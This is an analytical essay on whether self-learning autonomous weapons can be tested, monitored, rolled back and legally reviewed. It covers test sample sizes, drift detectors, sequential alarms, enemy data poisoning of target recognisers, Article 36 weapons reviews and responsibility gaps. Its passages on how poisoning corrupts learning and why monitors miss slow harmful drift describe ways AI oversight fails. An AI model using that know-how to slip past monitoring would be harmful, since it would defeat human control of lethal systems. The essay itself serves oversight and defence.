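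The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new equipment, which is more worrying for weapons that change quickly. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and were responsible for some programmes outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, which would seriously hinder anyone trying to use evidence from one weekly version to assess the next.

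The auditors identified a risk but did not confirm that the cuts had caused any faulty weapon to reach troops. The armed services run most trials themselves, so a smaller DOT&E doesn't reduce the number of missions flown, but it leaves fewer independent people who can say that 300 trials were too few or that the range had no farm lorries. Hegseth has defended accepting more risk in acquisition to lower the risk in operations. That trade is harder to make with a self-learning weapon, because any version that testers skip goes straight into operations.

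The test office has acknowledged some of the gaps. In its latest annual report, published in March 2026, it says that measuring the risk of AI-enabled systems will take more expertise in software integration and data analytics, and that it plans to study the effects of the workforce cuts. Outsiders will find it hard to follow the results. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on 30 July, arguing that adversaries could use AI to assemble them into profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish these reports online.

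Work on AI guidance is also behind. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Live trials are scarce even for weapons that don't learn. FlightGlobal reports that the AARGM-ER, a missile for attacking air defences, had three test shots in fiscal 2025, one of which succeeded. With so few shots, testers rely heavily on engineering analysis and simulation, and retraining a weapon's target recogniser makes both kinds of evidence less certain.

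Access to test ranges is another bottleneck. *US Army Unveils Plans to Allow Industry Testing of Weapons* (Bennet, 2026) reports that companies were waiting 12 to 18 months to book US Army ranges. A weapon updated weekly would go through 52 to 78 versions in that time. The army has since offered companies access to four American ranges and one in Morocco, but Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026) reports that the army can't guarantee a particular site or date. One site, Camp Grayling in Michigan, was due to start holding events with Ukrainian-style jamming in September, probably every quarter. Quarterly events would be useful for checking a major new version, but 13 weekly versions would come out between events.

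Sampson (2026), in *Pentagon eyes drone testing ground in Mississippi*, describes a US Special Operations Command plan to build an "Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground" for air, sea and ground drones at a NASA centre in Mississippi. This is the closest thing to a dedicated range for autonomous weapons. DOT&E's request for a credible synthetic range may be more useful for frequent software updates. Developers could run a weapon's real hardware and software against simulated conditions and test a new recogniser overnight, although the range would need its own validation against live trials.

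### Testing a limited range of change

More staff and better ranges would let an army test frozen versions faster. They could also make some learning testable, if the designers restrict it so that testers can find the worst case.

The munition might be allowed to learn only the minimum score at which it attacks, between 0.85 and 0.95, with the recogniser frozen. At 0.85 it would attack every vehicle that it would attack at a higher setting. Testers can therefore fix the setting at 0.85 and run 2,995 encounters with civilian vehicles. If there are no wrongful attacks, the result applies to every setting the munition could learn, for each vehicle it examines under similar conditions. The munition would still need a limit on search time to control how many vehicles it examines.

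A munition could also choose in flight among ten frozen recognisers, such as ones for different seasons and terrain. To be 95% confident that all ten have error rates below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 5,300 error-free trials of each, or 53,000 in total. That is expensive but possible in a good simulator. Twenty settings that learning can switch on or off give more than a million combinations, and testing each 2,995 times would take over 3 billion trials, which is not possible. A recogniser that adjusts millions of parameters has far more possible versions than that, and nobody knows which is the worst.

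Testers could try to avoid this problem by testing the learning process. They would simulate a campaign, let the munition learn during it, and then examine the resulting recogniser. If 299 independent campaigns all produced acceptable recognisers, the chance of a bad one would be below 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. Examining each recogniser with 2,995 trials would take almost 900,000 trials in total, which a fast simulator could perhaps manage. This approach is reasonable, and it might be enough for a weapon that learnt about wind or engine wear.

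If the weapon learns about targets, the result would hold only for campaigns like the simulated ones. An enemy who discovers that a certain arrangement of decoys corrupts the learning can show that arrangement to every munition, so failures that were independent in the tests would happen together in the war. Even without such an enemy, a 1 in 100 chance of bad learning in each munition would mean about one bad munition in a fleet of 100.

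Tests before fielding can therefore certify a frozen version of the weapon, or a range of change narrow enough for testers to try its worst case, but not a recogniser that can learn new targets from anything it encounters. An army that fielded such a recogniser would have to rely on detecting harmful learning after the weapon was in service.

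## Whether harmful learning can be detected and reversed in the field

To detect and reverse harmful learning in a recogniser, an army needs a record of what each munition sensed and did, a trustworthy account of what it hit, a statistical alarm that can tell a real decline in performance from bad luck, and an earlier version of the recogniser to restore. The account of what the munition hit is the hardest to get, and the alarm loses most of its value without it.

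A useful record includes the pictures the munition acted on, the score it gave each vehicle, and the exact state of the recogniser at that moment. A loitering munition destroys its own record when it dives, so it has to transmit the record first. A small recogniser with 5 million parameters takes up about 20 megabytes, which takes almost three minutes to send at one megabit per second. A munition that adjusts itself many times in a flight can't send every state over such a link, even without jamming.

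The weapon could send far less data if it carried a fixed set of labelled pictures, ran them through the recogniser after each adjustment, and transmitted only the answers that had changed. This in-flight regression test could show, before any attack, that the recogniser had begun to label a stored picture of a farm lorry as a tank, but it would not show how the recogniser handled vehicles missing from the set.

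### Drift detectors

Some drift detectors compare recent images with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. They can run immediately because they don't need to know what the vehicles were. But the size of a change may not show how dangerous it is. The first snow alters almost every image, perhaps without affecting how well the munition finds tanks. A few farm lorries carrying tyres can lead to deaths even though they barely alter the average image.

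In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a general difficulty in telling whether a model's performance has worsened. Correct labels are often missing or late, so engineers track changes in the data instead, but detecting a change does not show how it affects the model. The change may also come from faulty equipment, such as a dirty lens, rather than from the world outside. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating these two causes generally gave better estimates of a model's current performance.

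These detectors also vary widely in quality. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five of them by simulating 30 days of daily monitoring on records of people's incomes. With 50 records a day, one widely used detector raised an alarm on all 30 days although nothing had changed. Another missed almost all the drift that Singh introduced. The best detector averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days and detected strong drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. The worst detector improved sharply with more than about 200 records a day. However, a single munition may not see 200 vehicles in a day, and battlefield images are much messier than tables of incomes.

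Other detectors count the model's mistakes, which is closer to what a commander wants to know but requires knowing the correct answers. *What Changed?* (2026) reports an attempt to tune several of these detectors to give no false alarms on stable data. Two gave false alarms at every setting tried. The others still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, wrongly implying that the model needed retraining. On a weapon that retrains itself automatically, such a false alarm could start harmful learning.

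### A sequential test for wrongful attacks

Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If an ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and runs on fresh data every day, a weapon that has learned nothing harmful has a 79% chance of triggering at least one in 30 days. A sequential test adds up the evidence one outcome at a time and can hold the total chance of a false alarm at 5% however long it runs. Abraham Wald introduced the classic version in 1945. According to *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025), he and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that it needs the fewest observations, on average, of any test with the same error rates.

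Imagine that 1% of a fleet's attacks normally hit the wrong target, and that bad learning raises this to 3%. (The earlier examples counted failures per mission, but these are failures per attack.) After each confirmed outcome, an analyst updates a score that measures how much better the 3% rate explains the results than the 1% rate does:

- a wrongful attack adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10
- a correct attack adds ln(0.97/0.99), which is −0.020

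The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3.0. The results are then 20 times as likely under the higher rate, and a healthy weapon has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting there. If the rate really has risen to 3%, the average gain per outcome is

0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0132,

and 3.0 divided by 0.0132 is about 230 confirmed outcomes. About seven of them will be wrongful attacks. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) contains a proof that this ratio is a lower limit on the average for tests of this kind. The true average here is nearer 260, because each wrongful attack moves the score so far that it usually jumps past the alarm line.

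The calculation also assumes that the rate had already risen when counting began. After 500 outcomes from a healthy weapon, the score will typically have fallen to about −4.6. If the rate rises then, the score must first climb back to zero, which delays the alarm. Engineers can prevent this delay with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a version in which the score never falls below zero. With the same alarm line, it would detect the rise after about 190 outcomes on average. However, it no longer caps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and a healthy weapon would set it off about once in every 2,700 outcomes.

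All this assumes that somebody finds out what each attack hit. For a fleet that makes 20 attacks a day, the table shows how the basic figure of 230 grows when assessors can't do so for every attack.

| What assessors learn | Confirmed outcomes needed | Attacks by then | Days | Wrongful attacks by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true result of every attack | 230 | 230 | 12 | 7 |
| The true result of a random third | 230 | 690 | 35 | 21 |
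| The result of a random third, with half the wrongful attacks recorded as correct | 460 | 1,380 | 69 | 41 |

The last row describes a favorable case, in which the analysts know about the recording errors and have adjusted the test to look for a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. With the original test, the score would tend to fall even though the real rate had tripled, and the alarm would have only about a 30% chance of ever sounding.

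Rarer failures take longer to detect. If the munition's wrongful attacks rise from 2 to 10 in 10,000 missions, the test needs about 3,700 missions to detect the change. A fleet that flies 100 missions a day would take 37 days, even with perfect assessment. An army could update a sequential test after every attack, but this helps little when confirmed outcomes arrive so slowly.

### Battle damage assessment as a teacher

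Battle damage assessment is the military term for finding out what a strike did. For a self-learning weapon, it supplies the alarm with outcomes and may also supply the recogniser with labels for further training, but it is poorly suited to both uses.

Evidence of what a strike hit arrives late, because somebody has to obtain pictures from another drone or a satellite, or wait until troops reach the site. A recogniser that updates every night may have changed many times by then. The evidence is also incomplete, because smoke and bad weather hide some results, the enemy tows wrecks away, and attacks deep in enemy territory may never be assessed. The strikes that are easy to assess may also differ from the rest. For example, a munition that does well against tanks in open fields, where wrecks are visible, might do badly in villages, where nobody can check.

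The bias towards what the force expected to find is worse. For example, a munition might report a tank under tyres and hit a farm lorry carrying tyres, with its video ending at impact. An analyst later sees a burnt vehicle and a heap of burnt tyres where the report said there was a tank, and records a destroyed tank. The picture of the lorry then enters the training data with the label "tank", and the next version becomes slightly more likely to classify a similar lorry as a tank. If assessors correct one such mistake in three, the other two still train the recogniser to repeat the error. They may be the only pictures of such lorries it learns from, because it gets no strike reports on vehicles it left alone.

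The closest research on this problem concerns test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to incoming data without labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) made an image recogniser adapt in steps that were too large, and it soon gave every picture the same label. They note that such collapses often happen silently. One popular method trains the model to reduce its own uncertainty, so the model tends to grow more confident as it adapts, but that confidence does not prove it is right. With sensible settings, however, the same method kept the model within its error limit for longer than a model that did not adapt, as the researchers added more noise to the pictures.

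An army could make strike assessments better training data by hiding the weapon's report from the assessors and choosing at random which strikes to investigate. Thoroughly investigating one strike in ten would remove much of the bias, but it would then take about 2,300 attacks to collect the 230 outcomes the alarm needs. The army could also train the weapon only on pictures that people have labelled independently, and never on the army's own strike reports. That is probably safer, but it gives up much of the speed that made the army want learning in the field.

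### Deception and data poisoning

An enemy can corrupt what a recogniser learns by poisoning its data, or deceive it on a single occasion. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas describes a hypothetical case in which someone paints military insignia on civilian buses and disguises the real targets. The drone's software picks out the buses. The remote operators realise what has happened and switch it off, but Puscas warns that distant operators may take significantly longer to notice that a system is compromised. A frozen recogniser would stop making the error once the painted buses left the scene, but one that learnt from the scene could repeat it elsewhere.

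Models that adapt in use are vulnerable because they learn from incoming data without verifying it. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) explains that manipulated inputs can change a model's answers on other, untouched inputs in the same batch. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which concerns models that adapt locally and share what they learn, cites earlier work in which attackers took control of common adaptation methods using a small fraction of malicious examples.

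According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), models that keep learning resist traditional poisoning better than models trained once on a fixed dataset. But the survey warns of gradual poisoning, which is spread over many rounds of learning so that nobody notices. Sequential tests are also worst at detecting slow corruption. If an enemy raised the rate of wrongful attacks from 1% to only 1.5%, even a test designed to detect that rise would need about 2,700 confirmed outcomes.

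Defences have done fairly well in laboratories. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested learners that monitor networks of internet-connected devices, after training them on deliberately corrupted examples. Under the heaviest poisoning, the best scored 0.904 against false labels and 0.933 against added noise, on a scale where 1 means no missed detections and no false ones. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a check that detected a subtle attack that had succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) offers mathematical guarantees for online learners against an attacker who watches the model and adapts.

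Those guarantees assume that each new piece of data has a fixed probability of being poisoned. An army couldn't know that probability in a war, and an enemy that controls a stretch of road may control nearly everything a munition's sensors detect there. None of these experiments used a weapon's recogniser, so their scores are weak evidence of how a poisoned munition would behave. The experiments suggest that defences can make poisoning harder, but they don't justify letting a weapon learn new targets from scenes that the enemy can stage.

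### Diverging fleets

The sequential test adds up outcomes from one version of a weapon. In a fleet of 100 reusable drones that each learn on board, every drone needs its own test, because a pooled result could hide one that has learnt badly. A drone that makes two attacks a day, a third of them assessed, would take about 345 days to produce the 230 outcomes its test needs. Running 100 tests also makes a false alarm more likely. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the fleet at 5%, each drone's alarm line has to rise from ln 20 to ln 2,000, which increases the number of outcomes needed per drone to about 580.

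Keeping the fleet on one shared model makes harm much easier to detect, since every attack then counts towards the same test, but it also spreads each mistake to every unit. Puscas similarly argues that where drones share code, a hacker who seizes control of one could seize control of all. The better compromise is probably to send a new model to a few units first and compare them with the rest. That slows the update, and because a few drones produce outcomes slowly, the comparison would reveal only gross errors.

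### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring an old recogniser is technically simple when a drone is at its base, but choosing which version to restore is difficult. With nightly updates and 35 days before the alarm, about 35 versions are suspect, and the test doesn't show on which night the harm began. The safe choice is to restore the last version that people tested and approved, but this also discards anything useful the weapon has learnt since.

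The army also has to remove the cause of the fault. If poisoned pictures stay in the training data, the next round of learning can bring the fault back. For a language-model agent, the army would also have to restore the agent's stored notes to their earlier state. If one drone's bad learning has already entered a shared model, engineers may have to rebuild that model from a copy made before then. They can do this only if they kept such a copy and logged what each drone contributed.

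When jamming cuts the link, an order to revert to the approved version of the recogniser can't reach a munition in flight. The munition could carry that version and return to it automatically after, say, two hours without contact. A fixed onboard monitor of the kind used in runtime assurance could enforce this, since it only has to track the time. But an enemy could jam the link on purpose to bring back the approved recogniser, which can't detect tanks under tyres. The munition could also attack a lorry before the two hours are up.

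### Warnings before anyone is hurt

Supporters of learning in the field can reply that an army need not wait for seven wrongful attacks. Changes in the inputs, falling confidence and near misses all appear earlier and don't require anyone to inspect a wreck.

Some results suggest that changes in a model's input data can be detected without measuring its errors. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, tests on the inputs detected drift in 6 days, while a detector based on errors took 12. Schirmer and colleagues built an alarm that used the model's own uncertainty and needed no labels from the field. It responded to severe image noise within 25 batches.

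Other results are much less encouraging. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to estimate the first one's errors, and tested the combination on income data from different American states and years. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false, but it caught just 48% of the harmful changes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, compared alarms on a frozen image recogniser as its pictures grew noisier. Its average error passed the limit at step 600. An alarm that used one labelled picture per step sounded at about step 800, and adding 15 unlabelled pictures per step brought that forward to about 760. The alarm with no labels never sounded during the experiment. Unlabelled data therefore helped when added to confirmed outcomes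 but was a poor replacement for them.

Learning can also weaken the warning signal. Schirmer and colleagues found that their uncertainty alarm failed under severe changes for one family of adaptation methods. A different signal worked better, but confirming that a signal is still valid requires labelled data from the field, which the army lacks.

Near misses are more promising. Suppose operators abort 10% of attack runs because the target turns out to be civilian, and bad learning raises this to 30% while wrongful attacks rise from 1% to 3%. The same sequential test, applied to aborted runs, would need only about 20 runs, and the fleet would on average have made less than one wrongful attack by then. This is a strong argument for recording near misses, as the Senate's defence bill would require. But the method depends on an operator who watches each run and can stop it, so it works least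 well for weapons that operate alone. For those, the only evidence is the weapon's own scores, which may give no warning. For example, if the munition met no lorries carrying tyres in the week it learnt to attack them, there would be no near misses to record.

An early alarm's accuracy matters less if responding to it causes little disruption. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms where late detection does more harm, as it clearly does with a weapon. An army could pause learning and return to the approved recogniser whenever the inputs look unusual, and require confirmed outcomes only for bigger decisions, such as withdrawing the whole fleet. But new enemy camouflage also makes the inputs look unusual, so the alarm would often stop the learning when the army most wanted it.

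## Legal review and responsibility when a weapon changes itself

Alarms and rollback can limit the damage from bad learning only once the weapon is in use. Under the law of war, most states are expected to have government lawyers examine a new weapon before then, in a weapons review. If the weapon keeps learning, the lawyers have to decide when it has changed enough to count as a new weapon, and someone has to be responsible for attacks that no reviewer considered.

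### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the law would prohibit its use only in some circumstances, reviewers can attach conditions, such as keeping the weapon away from towns.

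More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but few appear to do the reviews that Article 36 requires. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The true number could be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that Article 36 also gives no concrete guidance on how to organise a review. SIPRI has described the procedures used in the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries, including Britain and Germany. Some governments have since become more open. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva where officials presented their national practices. Most parties to the protocol, though, still have no known process for reviewing any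 new weapon, including one that learns.

The United States has not joined the protocol and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. It reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of such policies, shows the July 2020 version. An authorised attorney asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. The U.S. Department of Defense has told SIPRI that its policy sets no single formal procedure for these reviews.

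Israel also reviews weapons, though it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires such reviews. Buchan thinks every state has at least a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because customary law obliges states to ensure respect for the law of war.

As written, American policy suits a self-learning weapon better than Article 36 does, because it expressly covers modified weapons, while Article 36 mentions only new ones. But American policy is narrower in requiring review only of weapons and weapon systems. Article 36 also covers other "means" of warfare, which in Buchan's view include software that picks out targets for people to approve. If such software learnt to mistake farm lorries for tanks and recommend them as targets, a party to the protocol would have a clearer duty than the United States to review it again. The loitering munition's recogniser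 should fall under both rules, since the munition can't choose a target without it.

### When a learned change makes a weapon new

States that review weapons generally treat some modified weapons as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) counts a weapon as new if a modification has changed its function. A Belgian officer told the ICRC that Belgium's practice is similar. The United Kingdom's published process calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Its submission to the UN, *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), recalls the government's 2024 commitment to adapt that process to AI.

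Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. A program that defends a state's own computer networks would need one if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone that engineers made lighter to save fuel would not. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano borrow a similar distinction from the law on cyber weapons, where significant changes call for a review but minor ones that don't change the operational effects do not. They admit that the distinction is hard to draw in practice.

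The result for the loitering munition depends on whether reviewers look at its function or its effects. If it learns to recognise tanks covered in tyres, and then also starts hitting farm lorries, its function is still to destroy tanks, but its effects have changed a great deal. Under US Army policy, a soldier who substantially changes a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. This rule works well when a soldier modifies a weapon, but it is less clear how it applies when the weapon changes through its own learning and nobody anticipated the effect.

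Belgium's 2018 procedure has a more useful trigger because it calls for a new evaluation whenever relevant new information appears after a review. A photograph of a burnt farm lorry would be enough to require one, without anyone having to decide whether a change in the recogniser's parameters counts as a modification.

### Better means or different behaviour

Under a stricter legal version of the claim that learning merely optimises a weapon, a learned change counts as optimisation only if the goal stays the same and the change doesn't increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, a weapon might learn to hit moving targets more often, but its designers would have to stop it from learning to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if firing closer would destroy more targets. Lawyers would not have to review learning that stayed within this constraint, though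 they might think a review prudent.

If a weapon's learning creates a new type of risk to civilians or raises an existing one, the weapon would need a new legal review. Commanders must take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons, and a person has to judge whether choosing the changed weapon still meets that duty.

The constraint fixes the weakest part of the optimisation argument. A recogniser that starts attacking lorries has kept its goal, but it needs a review because the risk to civilians has risen. But somebody has to measure that risk before they can classify the change, which can take thousands of trials. Deciding whether a new legal review is needed may therefore take most of the work of the review itself.

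For William Boothby, whether a weapon's learning is acceptable depends on what it learns. Learning to detect civilians and other protected people more reliably seems legally and ethically acceptable to him, but he rejects learning that lets a weapon "loosen pre-set constraints" reflecting the law on targeting. For cases in between, he wants tests to establish how the designers have limited the learning and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law. The table applies both approaches to the munition.

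| What the munition learns | Does it need a new review under the stricter optimisation test? | Where does it fall under Boothby's test? |
|---|---|---|
| To aim its dive ahead of a moving vehicle | No, if the risk to civilians doesn't rise | In between, so testers must check the possible outcomes |
| To veto attacks on farm lorries | No, if a longer search doesn't raise the risk per mission | Acceptable |
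| To find tanks under tyres | Yes, unless tests show no added risk to civilians | In between |
| To attack at a lower score than its approved minimum | Yes, if civilians face more risk | Unacceptable if the minimum exists to satisfy targeting law |

Boothby's acceptable category is safest when the munition has a separate filter that can only block attacks. In an ordinary recogniser, the same parameters affect every classification. If it learns from white farm lorries that white vehicles are usually civilian, it will make fewer mistakes about them, but it may also become more likely to attack green vehicles. Learning to protect civilians can therefore unintentionally loosen a limit on force.

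A recogniser with millions of adjustable parameters also has too many possible outcomes to test them all. Boothby's middle category, which includes the tyre-covered tanks, works only if the designers have limited what the munition can learn.

### Reviewing what the weapon could become

A plain reading of Article 36 would require reviewers to assess, before fielding, everything a weapon might learn during its service life. They would have to predict what it will encounter and how its software will respond, and judge whether each response would be lawful. That is probably impossible unless the learning is very tightly limited, so many lawyers favour repeated reviews after fielding.

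Article 36 exists to stop unlawful weapons before troops use them, but repeated reviews may come too late to do this, since a review of what a weapon learnt last week may concern behaviour it has already shown in combat. One proposed solution is for each review, including the one before fielding, to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Reviewers would also have to be sufficiently certain that the weapon won't go beyond that. A series of such reviews would meet Article 36 because each would cover what the weapon could learn before the next one.

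This condition ties the timing of reviews to the speed of learning. If a setting can move by at most *s* a night and is *m* away from the edge of the approved range, the next review is due within *m*/*s* nights. For example, suppose a munition attacks at a score of 0.92 and may lower this threshold by up to 0.01 a night. If reviewers have examined every threshold down to 0.85, the next review is due within seven nights. Doubling the permitted speed would halve the interval. A fixed monitor could enforce both the speed limit and the 0.85 floor.

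A recogniser that learns new targets has no comparable distance to measure. The anti-drone detector lost 90% of its original skill while its parameters barely changed direction, so a lawyer could not use a cap on nightly parameter changes to predict how differently the munition might behave by the end of the week. Reviewers can't honestly certify the coming week unless designers restrict the behaviour itself. For such a recogniser, meeting the condition again means freezing it between reviews.

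Reviewers also lack an agreed legal standard to hold the weapon to. Weapons reviews have traditionally left the choice of targets to commanders, but an autonomous weapon makes part of that choice, so its reviewers must assess how it does so. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia spoke of a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". It is unclear how either standard would translate into an error rate. Some experts say a machine should do at least as well as a trained human operator. Under that standard, reviewers would have to show that the munition will still meet it at the end of the interval.

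Legal review of a weapon that changes itself also poses practical problems. Reviewers need access to weapons at the front, which combat may prevent. If each weapon learns separately, reviewers may have to examine every one. Researchers have explored weapons that report their own learning so that users know when a review might be due, but a munition may not reliably identify which of its changes matter legally.

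### Quicker and repeated reviews

A review held after an attack comes too late to help the people killed in it. Reform proposals differ mainly in whether they call for reviewing a changed weapon before its first use or after an accident, to prevent another.

Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, the officers who described the tyre scenario for the Lieber Institute, want reviews to happen closer to the fighting. They call the Army's centralised process a single point of failure. Under their proposals, a unit's own lawyers could do preliminary reviews, and final approval would move up the legal chain as a weapon matures. Headquarters could also approve a base system and leave the review of modifications to lawyers at theatre level, who serve the command for a whole region. A streamlined board at headquarters would fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help screen and rank them.

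These reforms can meet the objection about timing when a developer retrains the recogniser, because a lawyer nearby could review the new version before crews load it. Even the Pentagon's ten-day target for counter-drone reviews would be too slow for an update that troops need within hours. The proposals do much less for learning in flight, when the munition changes without anyone reviewing the changes. McKee and Colclough rightly ask when routine retraining of an approved weapon on new enemy tactics should require a new review, but they leave the Army to answer.

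Buchan doubts that battlefield commanders and their legal advisers will have the technical knowledge to review AI-enabled weapons, or easy access to people who have it, if reviews are delegated to them. They may also not know enough law, because Article 36 reviews cover human rights and environmental rules as well as the law of war. A brigade lawyer could check whether an update added a new class of target, but would need an engineer and a set of test results to work out whether pictures of tyres had changed how the weapon treated farm lorries.

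Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, proposes that the developer supply this evidence. Each update would come with proof that it complies, including a record of what changed, what the change does not affect, and how the system performed in tests. A state could then review the update quickly. The proposal appears in an article that offers legal advice to manufacturers, which may explain its emphasis on winning sales, but the idea is sound because a state that receives the evidence with the update can review it before use.

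It works less well for retrained networks, because a developer can list the new training pictures but can't easily show what the retraining has left unchanged. The buyer must also do its own review. Buchan cites Red Cross guidance that a state can't simply rely on the manufacturer's view of a weapon's legality. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), add that reviewers often depend on performance data held by industry, and that contracts and trade secrets can limit access to it. When a munition updates itself, no developer is present to assemble this evidence, so the weapon would have to certify its own learning using stored tests that may not cover the target it is about to attack.

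In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, accepts that first accidents may be unavoidable and tries to stop them from happening again. Under this proposal, legal approval would be provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after a weapon is fielded and could change their conclusions immediately. Commanders would track civilian harm and share reports with each other and with their superiors.

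One of Kwik's hypothetical cases shows why sharing incident reports matters. Over a month, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from one angle, confuses the software. Several platoons each see what looks like an isolated accident. If they pooled their reports, a reasonable commander would suspect that the drones were unreliable around local civilians in general, and could stop using them or fly them only where no local civilians were present. Checking that nobody nearby was wearing distinctive clothes would not be enough, because nobody would yet have confirmed that clothing was the cause.

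The drones in this case do not learn. Their fault was there from the start, so a lesson from one platoon applies to the others and will still apply next month. With self-learning weapons, a report from one unit may not describe the rest, and the fault may have changed by the time the report arrives. The army could keep having accidents, each with a new cause. Kwik's method is still useful, since some learned errors will persist or spread through a shared model, but it offers less protection than it would with software that does not change after fielding. Kwik also acknowledges that reviews after fielding are not yet a legal duty, and that tracking harm after every attack may take people and sensors away from other tasks.

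Buchan rejects continuous review and wants a thorough review before use that sets conditions commanders can apply. If tests show that an armed ground vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians well only at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, reviewers should give commanders a checklist that confines it to those conditions. Where technical experts can't show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to limit it to defence or stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If these restrictions aren't enough, the state can't field the system.

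This puts the protection before the first attack, as the objection requires. But a checklist describes the version that reviewers examined. If the vehicle learns to drive differently, good weather may no longer be enough. Buchan's trigger for another review is a material change, which again someone has to notice. Applied strictly, Buchan's burden of proof would exclude a recogniser that learns new targets in flight from most operations, though the article never proposes a ban on learning.

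### Who answers for a learned error

In the earlier case, a munition learnt to look for tyres a few hours after its launch and then attacked a farm lorry. The developer can say that the learning software worked as designed. The testers can say that the version they tested would have ignored the lorry. The official who accepted the risk relied on the testers' results, and the commander relied on the official.

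Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. They argue that people deserve blame for a death only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it. At least one person usually meets both conditions when the weapon is an ordinary one, but the self-learning weapon killed the driver through behaviour that did not exist when any of these people made their decisions. The death may therefore be nobody's fault, even though it was not a simple mechanical failure.

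This argument is partly right, at least for criminal law. Kwik writes that a court can't establish the guilty state of mind needed for a conviction if the decision-maker did not know of the risk, even if someone could technically have discovered it. The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander would probably not be guilty of a crime if they had no reason to suspect the recogniser.

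The strongest argument for holding the approving official responsible is that the official chose to field a weapon that would change. The official could not have predicted an attack on a farm lorry, for example, but did know that the weapon might learn to attack kinds of targets nobody had tested it on. An officer who let a sentry rewrite the rules of engagement overnight would have to answer for that decision, whoever the sentry shot the next day. Similarly, an official who approves a self-learning weapon cannot treat its learning as an outside event.

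The detection delay strengthens this reply. In the earlier fleet example, with a third of the results confirmed, the alarm took about 35 days to go off, and by then the fleet had made about 14 more wrongful attacks than it would have at the normal rate. The commanders had no warning, so it would be harsh to blame them for those 14. But an official could have calculated this before signing, and chose to accept the delay.

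Other people can also be at fault. A tester would be responsible for claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after only 299 missions without a failure, as would a developer who knew that staged scenes could corrupt the learning and didn't tell the buyer. Pump Court Chambers warns manufacturers that courts in several jurisdictions have been willing to question companies and their managers about what they supplied and what they knew, though it names no cases.

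Commanders also have duties under Directive 3000.09, which requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports. Kwik considers it unreasonable to keep using a system after reports have shown the danger. If a commander learned about the lorry and then launched a second munition without new precautions, the responsibility gap would largely close.

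Under that rule, commanders are blameless until warnings reach them, so an army that rarely investigates its strikes will have many blameless commanders. Kwik assumes that users act in good faith and doesn't address armies that prefer not to know. Responsibility for a self-learning weapon therefore has to include the decision about how closely to monitor it. An official who approves learning without arranging for anyone to check the results leaves everyone else without the warnings that would make them responsible.

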